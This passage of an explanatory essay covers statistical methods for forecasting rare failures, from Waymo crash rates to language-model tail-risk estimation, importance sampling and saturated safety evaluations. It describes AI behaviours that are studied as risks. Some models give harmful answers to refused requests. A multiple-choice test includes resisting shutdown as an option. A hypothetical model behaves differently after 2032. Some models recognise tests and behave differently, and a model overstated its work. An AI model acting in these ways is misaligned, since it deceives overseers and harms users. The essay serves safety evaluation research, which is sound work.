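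With so few expected deaths, the conclusion can also depend on which deaths are counted. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a death in Dallas in August, after the period that Waymo's figures cover. A car hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault, which is fair as long as human drivers' crashes are counted the same way, but a crash like this is little evidence of how well the robotaxi drove.

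The large fall in serious injuries is another reason to expect fewer deaths, although the cars might avoid the kinds of crash that injure people but not the kinds that kill. Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, also suggest there would be fewer deaths. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Human drivers had caused these crashes, so the simulations could not reveal new kinds of fatal crash that only a robotaxi would cause.

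Schneier pairs Kalra and Paddock's paper with an article by a neurosurgeon who calls driverless cars a "public health breakthrough" and compares them to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment is working too well to withhold. Waymo's figures for serious injuries are about strong enough to justify stopping such a trial, but the evidence on deaths alone is still very limited.

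The system also keeps changing, but Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions because separating them would weaken the statistics. Suppose its latest version had driven a tenth of the miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about six serious crashes and cause about a third of a death over that distance. A record with no serious crashes would therefore still be informative, but the absence of deaths would show almost nothing. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, warns that every software update, change of equipment or new area makes past results a weaker guide. He criticises the industry for declaring victory before it has statistical confidence about deaths.

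Even a precise death rate could hide a serious problem. Koopman imagines that self-driving cars reduce US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child hit on a school crossing by a speeding car that ran a red light. Few people would accept those cars, despite the much lower death rate. Waymo's recall of nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 involved a much milder problem. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that the recall followed several incidents in which the cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. Waymo could correct this specific fault without waiting for its overall crash rate to change.

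## Forecasting severe failures from milder signs

The fall in Waymo's serious crashes gives some reason to expect fewer deaths, even though there are still too few deaths to measure a change directly. Developers of language models can use milder signs more precisely. A model usually answers the same query differently each time, so a query that produced a safe answer in a test may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. By measuring that chance, a developer can learn which queries are most likely to cause a failure, even if none failed in the test.

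Two medicine assistants might both pass 1,000 tests, so a simple count of failures doesn't distinguish them. But if, on the riskiest query, the first assistant has a one-in-a-billion chance of recommending a dangerous dose and the second has a one-in-ten chance, the first is probably safer.

### How close a query comes to causing a failure

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

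Such a count is very sensitive to false alarms. A grader that wrongly flagged an average of one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to about 63% of the requests. But for 82% of the requests, the grader flagged none of Olmo's 10,000 answers, so its false alarm rate on that model must be lower than one in 10,000.

Small changes in wording can also greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. When Angell and colleagues asked the model Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated its chance of a harmful answer at about one in a million. For the riskiest of 25 rewordings, the estimate was 19%. A developer therefore needs to measure the risk for many queries and work out how it varies.

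### What extreme value theory adds

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river records. Its central result is that the largest of many independent quantities tends to follow one of three types of distribution, much as their average tends to follow a bell curve. Both results hold under fairly general conditions.

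A related formula describes the values above a high threshold u. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) gives it in a form equivalent to this one:

P(X > x, given that X > u) ≈ (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ)

Here σ sets the scale and γ the shape. If γ is positive, very large values are fairly common, as with the sizes of cities. If γ is negative, the values have an upper limit. As γ approaches zero, the formula becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ), an exponential tail, in which each equal increase in x multiplies the remaining fraction by the same factor. The logarithm of that fraction plotted against x is a straight line, which is easy to extend.

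The formula applies only to the extremes, so statisticians fit it to a small number of the largest observations and ignore the rest.

### From ten scores to a forecast

In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used this theory to forecast how language models would behave in much wider use than their tests. The researchers first estimate each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They then convert it to a score, using natural logarithms:

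score = −log(−log p)

The score rises without limit as p approaches 1, so extending a straight line can never produce a probability above 100%. If S is the fraction of queries that score at least this high, the method assumes that, among the riskiest queries,

log S = a × score + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, they set S to 1/n, solve for the score, and convert it back to a probability.

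Suppose the developer of the medicine assistant tests 999 queries to see how often it recommends an adult dose for a child. The developer counts the highest score as one that a query in 1,000 would reach, the second highest as one that two in 1,000 would reach, and so on. These are four of the ten highest:

| Rank | Chance of an adult dose (p) | Score | S | log S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00100 | −1.93 | 1/1,000 | −6.91 |
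| 2 | 0.00054 | −2.02 | 2/1,000 | −6.21 |
| 5 | 0.00021 | −2.13 | 5/1,000 | −5.30 |
| 10 | 0.00010 | −2.22 | 10/1,000 | −4.61 |

If the developer ran each query once, the ten riskiest together would have only about a 0.3% chance of producing a failure. But the scores lie close to the line log S = −8.0 × score − 22.4. For the riskiest query in a million, log S is −13.8, so the line predicts a score of about −1.07, which corresponds to about a 5% chance of producing an adult dose. For the riskiest in a billion, it predicts a 29% chance.

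Small risks from many queries add up, so the Anthropic researchers forecast this combined risk as well as the risk from the riskiest query. They did this by drawing probabilities at random from the measured scores and the extended line.

Measuring such small probabilities can take a lot of computation. Running each of the 999 queries 10,000 times would require about ten million answers. The developer could instead try ten million different queries once each, and would expect about 30 failures from the riskiest 1% alone. The forecast saves work mainly when realistic queries are scarce or the developer can find p with less computation.

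A developer can use the probabilities a model computes for each possible next token to calculate the chance of one exact sentence. This takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate any answers. Anthropic used this method in most of its experiments, but it counts only one of the many forms a harmful answer can take. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the chance of any harmful answer by importance sampling, which draws answers from a less safe version of the model and corrects for the difference.

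### How accurate the forecasts were

The Anthropic researchers wrote target sentences containing dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model generated 100,000 queries intended to draw the information out. The researchers tried to use samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries would be. They tested two Claude models and their base versions, which had not been trained to act as assistants.

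The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. The new method was within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. If that percentage and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average. Some of these errors matter little in practice, because the probabilities were as low as 10⁻⁴⁰, and confusing 10⁻⁴⁰ with 10⁻³⁵ would not change any decision about releasing a model.

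Increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude.

The researchers also ran a smaller but more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled answers repeatedly and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about three when assuming that the riskiest query in the test would remain the riskiest. The forecasts were useful but incomplete as a warning, catching 75% of the cases where no test query succeeded more than half the time but a later one did.

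Another experiment tested forecasts of behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. The researchers wrote about 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that set up a model for jobs such as sales or medicine. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Developers most need forecasts for questions where no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the likelier one. On those questions the advantage was smaller, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

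None of these experiments extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and then serves a billion has to extrapolate by six orders. The researchers expect the method to work at larger scales, but it was impractical to generate the millions or billions of queries needed to check. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails. To reduce this problem, the researchers suggest repeating the forecast with real queries after release to see how quickly the highest probabilities are rising.

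Angell and colleagues also tested similar forecasts, using 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the riskiest of the other 70%. They report accurate results, but the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first. Rewordings of the same request probably appeared in both groups, which would make the forecast easier.

### Why the line can be too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out mathematically where the errors in Anthropic's forecasts come from. Apart from a remainder that is small for many distributions,

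forecast score − actual highest score = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term

The rank term arises because the developer doesn't know how rare the highest test score is. In the example, the method treats the highest of 999 scores as one that one query in 1,000 would reach, but by luck it could be a one-in-300 score or a one-in-5,000 score. On the logarithmic scale of the graph, the top scores are on average rarer than the method assumes, which usually makes the forecast too high. If the developer fits the line to ten scores and extrapolates from 1,000 queries to a million, the average effect is the same as forecasting for nearly ten times too many queries, which would turn a true risk of 5% into a forecast of about 11%.

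This may help explain why Anthropic's forecasts for dangerous information were too low only 34% of the time, whereas forecasts from an unbiased method would be too low about half the time. Schwarzer and Niekum show that placing the scores slightly differently on the graph removes the average bias. The random part of the rank term remains, even for a perfectly straight tail.

The curvature term depends on the shape of the tail. For three standard distributions, the table shows the result of drawing a line through the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 values and extending it to one in a million.

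| Distribution of scores | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | Line's forecast for 1 in a million | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4.6 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Gaussian (bell curve) | 2.3 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Pareto (power law, exponent 2) | 10 | 32 | 96 | 1,000 |

The line fits the exponential tail exactly. It is somewhat too high for the Gaussian, whose extreme values thin out faster, and far too low for the Pareto. Under extreme value theory, the curvature of Gaussian tails matters less as the test grows, but the theory doesn't guarantee that 1,000 queries are enough. For Pareto tails, the problem remains however large the test is.

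To see how real tails behave, Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. For each prompt, they measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

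An offensive first word is a crude measure of harm, and the method gave different results with other measures. An earlier version of the paper applied it to the length of one small model's answers and to an automatic rating of their toxicity. Those forecasts were too high on average, apparently because the scores had an upper limit. A developer therefore can't correct every forecast with the same safety margin.

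### When a whole group is missing from the test

The occupancy term is the most serious for safety. It appears when a rare group of queries is much riskier than the rest and the test happens to contain none of those queries.

Suppose one query to the medicine assistant in 100,000 concerns a child who takes two medicines with the same active ingredient, and the assistant gives a dangerous answer to half of these queries. If the group makes up a fraction g of all queries, the chance that m test queries contain none of it but n later queries contain at least one is

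(1 − g)^m × [1 − (1 − g)^n]

This is 99% for 999 test queries and a million later ones. The developer would still forecast that the riskiest query among a million fails about 5% of the time. But the million queries would include about ten from the missing group, and about five of those would produce dangerous answers.

This error always makes the forecast too low, and it is most likely for the failures the forecast is meant to cover. A group that makes up more than a few queries in 1,000 will probably appear in the test, and one that makes up far less than one in a million probably won't appear in a million uses. A group between those limits is likely to be missing from the test but appear in later use. The further a developer extrapolates, the wider this range becomes. The rank term's upward bias does little to offset the error, because the missing group's scores can exceed the forecast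 by any amount.

Anthropic compares its method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also illustrates the risk. In summer, many lakes have a layer several metres down where the temperature falls abruptly, and this drop can't be predicted from readings taken above it.

Better statistics can't solve this on their own. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if scores on common queries carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecast based only on the common queries can be reliable. A test that happens to include one or two members of the group isn't much better, because one or two unusual scores out of ten can greatly change the slope of the line. Small changes in what people ask can also make forecasts unreliable. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard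 measures and still differ by any amount in their extreme scores, if the number of uses is large enough.

Fixing failures probably makes severe ones harder to forecast from milder signs, because broad fixes leave behind isolated failures that are likely to have little connection to anything in the test. The forecast could then look better while the worst risk stayed the same.

### Training a model to fail predictably

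Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small group, representing the test, and a large group, representing later use. They forecast the large group's highest scores from the small group and train the model to reduce the forecast error.

Training can make a model's failures easier to forecast by making the model more dangerous. In one trial without a safeguard, the average squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a harmful answer rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks any training signal that would directly raise the risk of a harmful answer to a query.

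The first test used a language model with 600 million parameters that was told never to reveal a secret password. About one prompt in 300 was an especially strong, computer-optimised attack. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a later set of 891 usually contained at least one. With new passwords, the training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, making the error itself roughly eight times smaller. Training the model only to keep the password secret reduced the squared error by less than a factor of six, though it lowered the highest risk by about as much as the other training did.

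The second experiment used a small program that had to cross a grid to reach a goal. A few layouts contained many traps. The score measured how much worse the program's route was than the best possible one, so scores can measure the severity of a failure as well as its probability. The new training method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15. The new method did better only after a statistical correction to both sets of forecasts, when the factors were 52 and 26. It also reduced the worst result more than ordinary training did.

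The method was harder to apply to the toxic WildChat prompts. In the first attempts, the models stopped giving sensible replies. A gentler version preserved normal replies. It reduced the total squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

Training on a risk score can also make the score a less reliable measure of risk. The score in the password experiment covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have lowered it by revealing the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each of several larger models. The original model revealed the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none.

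The largest model they trained had eight billion parameters. Their two main experiments used artificial tasks, and the new passwords and layouts were of the same kinds as those in training. Strong attacks and trap-filled layouts were rare in the small test groups, but the researchers had included plenty of both in the training set. A developer can do the same only for a dangerous group that someone has already found or thought of.

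## Provoking rare failures and correcting the estimate

A developer who has found a dangerous group of queries still has to measure how often it leads to failures. If the medicine assistant answers one of these queries with a dangerous dose once in 100,000 tries, 1,000 test answers have only about a 1% chance of including a dangerous dose. Extrapolating from the riskiest test queries doesn't avoid the problem, because the developer first has to measure small probabilities like this one.

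Red-teaming can make a failure appear sooner, but it doesn't show how often users will encounter it. Two classical statistical methods provoke a rare event and still estimate its natural frequency. Importance sampling uses a version of the system that fails more often, then corrects the estimate for the difference. Subset simulation approaches the rare event through a series of milder ones.

### A worked example of importance sampling

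Suppose the developer makes a second version of the assistant that is more likely to fail, and asks it about the same child. Two of the possible answers are dangerous.

| Answer | Chance from the real assistant | Chance from the altered one | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double dose | 8 in a million | 10% | 0.00008 |
| Adult dose | 2 in a million | 10% | 0.00002 |

The weight is the probability that the real assistant gives the answer, divided by the probability that the altered one does. The developer can calculate each by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens under that assistant.

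In 1,000 answers from the altered assistant, the developer should see about 100 double doses and 100 adult doses. Their weights add up to 100 × 0.00008 + 100 × 0.00002 = 0.01. Dividing by 1,000 gives one in 100,000, which is the real assistant's failure rate. In general, for k answers x from the altered system,

estimated failure rate = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here p is the probability under the real system, q is the probability under the altered one, and h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered system can produce every failure the real one can.

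The typical error in this example is about 8%. Getting the same precision from the real assistant alone would take about 17 million answers. Few altered systems will work as well as the one here.

### From single tokens to harmful answers

Research on language models began with a much simpler kind of failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimated how often a small model's top choice for the next token would be a particular, very unlikely one. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the token, was more accurate than extrapolating from the scores the model gave to possible tokens. Both methods were more accurate than plain sampling.

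The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to use such estimates to reduce the worst behaviour of AI systems, according to its *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. Wu and Hilton explain that training a model to lower the estimate would generalise adversarial training, which trains models on inputs that make them fail. In principle, a developer could then make a failure less likely without having seen an example.

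Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers, including harmful ones that a model gives only once in thousands of tries. Using an altered model, they matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate failure rates near one in 10,000, although that many from the real model would have only a 5% chance of containing a failure.

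They could check these estimates only where plain sampling also found failures, so they left out of the comparison any request for which it found none. They had sampled 10,000 plain answers for each request. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, those answers would contain one failure on average, so the rate measured by plain sampling was itself rough. Some of their estimates are far lower, including one of about one in 200 billion for the model Phi-4, which nobody could realistically confirm by counting failures.

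The method did worse in tests reported in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). With about 1,000 answers to each of three requests, its average estimates for Llama-3.1-8B were wrong by 31%, 44% and 129%. But Liu and colleagues were comparing it with their own method, and on two of the requests their altered model failed less often than the real one. The failures were also fairly common, with rates between 0.25% and 3.8%. At those rates, a single plain sample of the same size would typically be wrong by 16% to 62%, so importance sampling could improve little on plain sampling.

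A better test uses very rare events whose true probabilities researchers can calculate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses events such as a particular token appearing in a short text. The model assigns that token a probability at every step, so the researchers could calculate the true rate without waiting for the token to appear. Plain sampling would need about 100 billion texts to measure the rate of a one-in-a-billion event to within 10%.

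They trained an altered model for each event. On the smaller of their two models, for events with rates between one in ten million and one in a billion, an estimate from 128 texts was typically within a factor of 15 of the truth in 95% of repeated trials. Even including the training of the altered model, the method used on average over 800 times less computing than plain sampling, but at most 11 times less when the text had to contain three tokens in any order. The models were small, the texts were at most 50 tokens long, and a program could recognise each event with certainty, whereas a dangerous dose is much harder to define.

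Importance sampling could also help a developer confirm a fix. Suppose the medicine assistant swaps two children's doses once in 100,000 reruns of a saved conversation, and a change to the assistant cuts this to once in a million. Confirming the improvement by plain counting would take close to a million reruns both before and after the change. A few thousand might be enough with an altered version as good as the one in the example. The result would apply only to that conversation, and it could be falsely reassuring if the change had shifted the failures to answers that the altered version seldom gives.

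### A worked example of subset simulation

Subset simulation works on the unaltered system, but it needs a measure of severity. For the medicine assistant, this could be how far the recommended dose exceeds the correct one.

The developer starts with 1,000 typical queries and keeps the 100 with the largest excess, which might all be at least 10%. The developer then makes small changes to these queries, rejecting any change that brings the excess below 10%, until there are 1,000 queries again. The method for choosing changes has to preserve how common each kind of query is. In the new set, the worst tenth might exceed the correct dose by 30%. In the third set, the worst tenth might exceed it by 60%, and in the fourth, a tenth might receive at least double the correct dose. The chance of a double dose is then

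0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

This takes 3,700 queries, because 100 carry over from each set to the next. If the queries in each set were independent, the typical error would be about 19%, and plain sampling would need about 280,000 queries to match it. In practice the error is larger, because the changed queries resemble the ones they came from. The saving grows as failures become rarer. For example, a one-in-100-million failure needs eight stages and about 7,300 queries.

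*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RareTrap, a version that needs only a model's responses, and uses it to estimate how often prompts lead models to produce extremely long or repetitive answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 answers had at least 492 tokens. In the next two sets, the cutoffs for the longest tenth were 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and 23.3% of the final set reached the target of 6,000. The estimated rate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or 2.33 in 10,000. A plain sample of 3,700 prompts, the number RareTrap used, would produce fewer than one such answer on average.

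The 200 prompts that Eshra and colleagues give as RareTrap's minimum were enough only when at least one prompt in ten caused the behaviour, in which case RareTrap simply counts the prompts that do. Rarer behaviour took between 1,900 and 3,700 prompts. In four comparisons, RareTrap's average estimates agreed with those from plain sampling, but the researchers make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer behaviour.

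Length provides natural intermediate steps, but many failures don't have any. An answer either swaps the two children's doses or doesn't. The developer could start with answers that confuse the children's names, but the queries that cause the most of these might not be the ones that cause swapped doses.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (ICML 2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues presented a broader framework for defining a rare event, estimating its probability and studying examples of it. They demonstrated it on a small model that writes children's stories, looking for stories that were unusually hard to read. Their program repeatedly cut a story short, had the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the result with a bias towards difficult text. It then combined runs with different degrees of bias and corrected for it. According to the paper's plain-language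 summary, 8 million generations were enough to study texts with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion.

Nobody has confirmed that frequency by counting. When Yang and colleagues tried the same sampling method on their token events, it estimated fairly common events well but found no cases of events rarer than about one in 100,000. They suggest that small rewrites rarely reach isolated cases. If so, the method will often miss the failures that remain after broad fixes, because most of them are isolated.

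Liu and colleagues apply a related idea to partly written answers. Suppose the real model has written the beginnings of 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000. If one looks likely to lead to a failure, the program can replace it with ten copies, each with a weight of 1/10,000, and let the model finish them separately. It drops some of the beginnings that look less likely to lead to a failure and transfers their weight to similar ones. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the answers that fail.

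On one story prompt, where about one story in 80,000 was toxic, the best version was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Its main advantage appeared when the researchers broadened their definition of toxicity, which raised the true rate almost sevenfold. Estimates that reused the new method's samples stayed within 15% of the true rate, while estimates from the altered model's samples were about 58% too low, because the researchers had designed that model to find only the original kind of failure. A developer who discovers a new kind of failure would therefore have to make another altered model.

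### Failures the altered system seldom produces

The altered system must produce every kind of failure the real one does, often enough for each to appear in the sample. Suppose the real medicine assistant also tells a parent to repeat the dose every hour in four of every 100,000 answers, which raises its total failure rate from one to five in 100,000. If the altered version gives this advice only once in a million answers, there is a 99.9% chance that a sample of 1,000 won't include it. The estimate would then stay at about one in 100,000, a fifth of the real rate.

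If the failure does appear, its weight is 40, so a single case raises the estimate to about 4%, which is 800 times too high. The estimate is still correct on average, but that is of little use to a developer who runs the test once.

The developer gets no warning from the usual result, because all the weights they see are small and similar. Yang and colleagues use the spread of the weights to guide training, but caution that it can't show whether the altered model covers failures that have not appeared. Angell and colleagues partly address the problem by blending the altered model with the real one, so that every answer remains possible, though some may still be too unlikely to turn up.

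Searching over inputs can also miss rare failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so it estimates their probability as zero. A developer can alter the system in several different ways and compare the resulting estimates. If they disagree, the lower ones may well leave out some failures.

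### When a few answers determine the estimate

Even an altered system that produces every kind of failure can give poor estimates if the weights vary too much. In *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015), Chatterjee and Diaconis show that, in a fairly general setting, an accurate estimate takes about e^D samples, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) applies this to rare events, with D comparing the real system's failures with everything the altered system produces. If D is 5, an accurate estimate takes about 150 samples, but if D is 20, it takes almost 500 million.

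Mistakes by the grader can also receive large weights. In the first example, the altered assistant gives a safe answer 80% of the time and the real one almost always does, so a safe answer has an average weight of about 1.25. If the grader wrongly flags one of the 800 or so safe answers, the estimate rises by 0.00125, which is 125 times the true failure rate. Importance sampling therefore needs a grader with as few false alarms as plain counting does. But the developer can see which answers have the largest weights and ask an expert to check those first.

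### Choosing the queries

All these estimates depend on which inputs the tester chooses. A failure rate of 1% on one kind of query means one failure in 100,000 queries overall if that kind makes up a thousandth of them, but one in 100 million if it makes up a millionth. Angell and colleagues estimated rates for fixed lists of requests, so their results depend even on how each request is worded.

RareTrap's prompts are even further from ordinary use. Each consists of 40 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary of the model under test or of a separate model. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6. One Nemotron model produced more than 20,000 tokens in 54.5% of cases when the prompts came from its own vocabulary, but in 0.93% when they came from a small Qwen model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their results as "controlled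 reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". Developers can still use them to compare models on the same prompts.

Starting from realistic conversations would make the rates more meaningful. Eshra and colleagues note that OpenAI already simulates deployment this way, but that its direct counts are less precise for very rare behaviour. Angell and colleagues suggest building a model of ordinary users and applying importance sampling to the queries it generates.

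Queries that are realistic today may still omit inputs that will trigger failures later. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Failures might be extremely rare in tests run before then and common afterwards. Hilton argues that, for such cases, examining a model's internals is more promising than looking only at its outputs.

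### Why long agent runs are harder

An agent can take hundreds of steps, and each one makes these problems worse. More steps give the agent more ways to fail, so an altered agent is more likely to miss one. The tester also has to choose or simulate the agent's inputs, including files, websites and replies from people. The weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. If the altered agent is half as likely as the real one to take each of 20 steps on the way to a failure, that run has a weight of about a million.

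The number of samples needed can grow faster than the length of a run. If each token adds 0.05 to D, an answer of 100 tokens needs about 150 samples, while one of 1,000 tokens needs about 5 × 10²¹. A carefully designed altered agent could reduce the difference per token, but it would have to keep it small throughout the run. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns, but tested their method only on single replies.

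Subset simulation avoids these weights, and some agent failures have natural stages it could use. For example, an agent might open a forbidden file, find a password in it, and use the password to enter another system. To study the later stages, the developer would need many varied runs that had reached the earlier ones. Copying a run halfway through would mean copying the files, accounts and websites the agent had changed, as well as the text it had written.

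In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri propose a method that needs neither weights nor a ladder of severity. They blend the real model's token predictions with those of a less safe version and measure how often each of several blends fails. On their test requests, the logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly in a straight line as the real model's share increased. If a blend with 50% of the real model fails once in 10 tries and a blend with 60% fails once in 100, extending the line to 100% gives an estimated failure rate of one in a million for the real model.

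Small counting errors can change the estimate a lot. If the second blend had failed three times in 100 instead of once, the same calculation would give about one in 4,000. Pernice and Aranguri reduce this problem by fitting the line to more blends.

Their 30-fold saving applies to a narrower task than estimating a rate. They took harmful requests that a 4-billion-parameter model had refused 100 times in a row and predicted which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. Their method beat importance sampling, but they ran importance sampling with the less safe model unchanged, whereas Angell and colleagues had adjusted theirs to get more precise estimates.

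Pernice and Aranguri say the same procedure could work on any pass-or-fail test, including long conversations. A developer could run the blended agent from start to finish and count its failures, without multiplying hundreds of ratios. But they warn that the straight line may not hold in other settings. To check whether it holds for long agent runs, someone would have to count enough of the real agent's failures to compare with the prediction.

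## When safety evaluations stop telling models apart

Importance sampling and subset simulation estimate how often a model fails in a known way. Before a release, developers rely more on ordinary evaluations, which lose much of their value once they are saturated. An evaluation is saturated when almost all models score so close to its limit that their scores no longer distinguish them.

Suppose the developer of the medicine assistant has a safety test of 500 questions. The current version gives two bad answers and a new version gives one, so they score 99.6% and 99.8%. If both versions had the same true failure rate of 0.3%, their scores would still differ about three times in four. Showing that the new version fails half as often would take about 9,000 questions per version, by the same calculation as for confirming a fix. If the failure rates were 40% and 20%, the original 500 questions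 would be enough, because a difference between 200 failures and 100 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

A saturated test can also miss a large deterioration. If a new version failed on 0.2% of questions instead of 0.02%, it would still have a 37% chance of getting all 500 right.

One of Anthropic's tests no longer tells recent Claude models apart. It consists of 300 election-related requests that Claude should decline, such as requests for help deceiving voters. Claude Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to all but one of them (99.67%), and four other recent Claude models responded harmlessly to all 300.

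### Why a model might get a perfect score

Suppose the medicine assistant gets every question about children's weights right. It may have stopped confusing pounds with kilograms, or the questions may be too easy because each one states the unit, whereas a real parent might write only "she's 30". Or the assistant may recognise the exam-like questions as a test and check its answers more thoroughly than it would for a parent. Recognising a test is called evaluation awareness, and it matters when it changes what the model does.

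The score is the same in all three cases, so the developer needs further tests to tell them apart.

| Reason for the perfect score | Result on harder questions | Result on the same questions inside real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant no longer confuses the units | Passes | Passes |
| The questions were too easy | Fails some | Passes |
| The assistant recognises the test | May still pass | Fails some |

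Several of these reasons can apply at once. Making a test harder can make it easier to recognise as a test, because contrived questions look less like ordinary use. A model might then pass the harder version because it recognises the test, rather than because it would behave safely in ordinary use.

### When a dangerous ability goes off the scale

Some safety tests measure how much a model could help a malicious user, so a high score is worrying. If such a test saturates, the developer can no longer tell how dangerous the model is.

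Anthropic's test of whether a model can run a political influence campaign stopped distinguishing between models. The model controls accounts on simulated social media platforms and has to keep a campaign going for several weeks, despite banned accounts and limits on posting. The two scenarios involve discouraging a candidate's supporters from voting and inflaming divisions between groups. Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each level of difficulty and reports the median score at the hardest level. It uses a version of the model with less training to refuse, because the released models decline these tasks.

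Anthropic introduced the current form of the test with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, when the model scored 23.5 and 26.0 out of 32. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was still far from able to run an operation by itself. By the start of September, Mythos 5.1 had scored 29.5 and 28.5. The test could still show that Mythos 5.1 was better at this than Opus 5, but not whether it could run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, which was the threshold Anthropic was worried about.

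Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test was saturated and because copies of Claude had played the people being manipulated. Using copies meant the test could not show whether real people would come to trust the model or keep their changed beliefs. Both reasons are sound, but neither is evidence that the model lacks the ability. A cautious developer would assume the model has it until a better test showed otherwise. Anthropic says it is strengthening its safeguards while it develops that test.

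Anthropic has also stopped running many of its older tests of whether a model could automate AI research, because recent models beat the best human scores on them. For Mythos 5.1, the most important evidence was the judgement of staff who used the model in their daily work and did not think it was close to replacing them. Anthropic says it is less confident in its assessment than it used to be, partly because its most concrete tests have saturated.

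Critics of such judgements object that outsiders can't check them as they can a score, and that a developer that wants to release a model may find reasons to be reassured. But staff who use a model for weeks may notice weaknesses that no test covers. Staff who used Mythos 5.1, for example, reported that it often presented guesses as facts and exaggerated how complete its work was.

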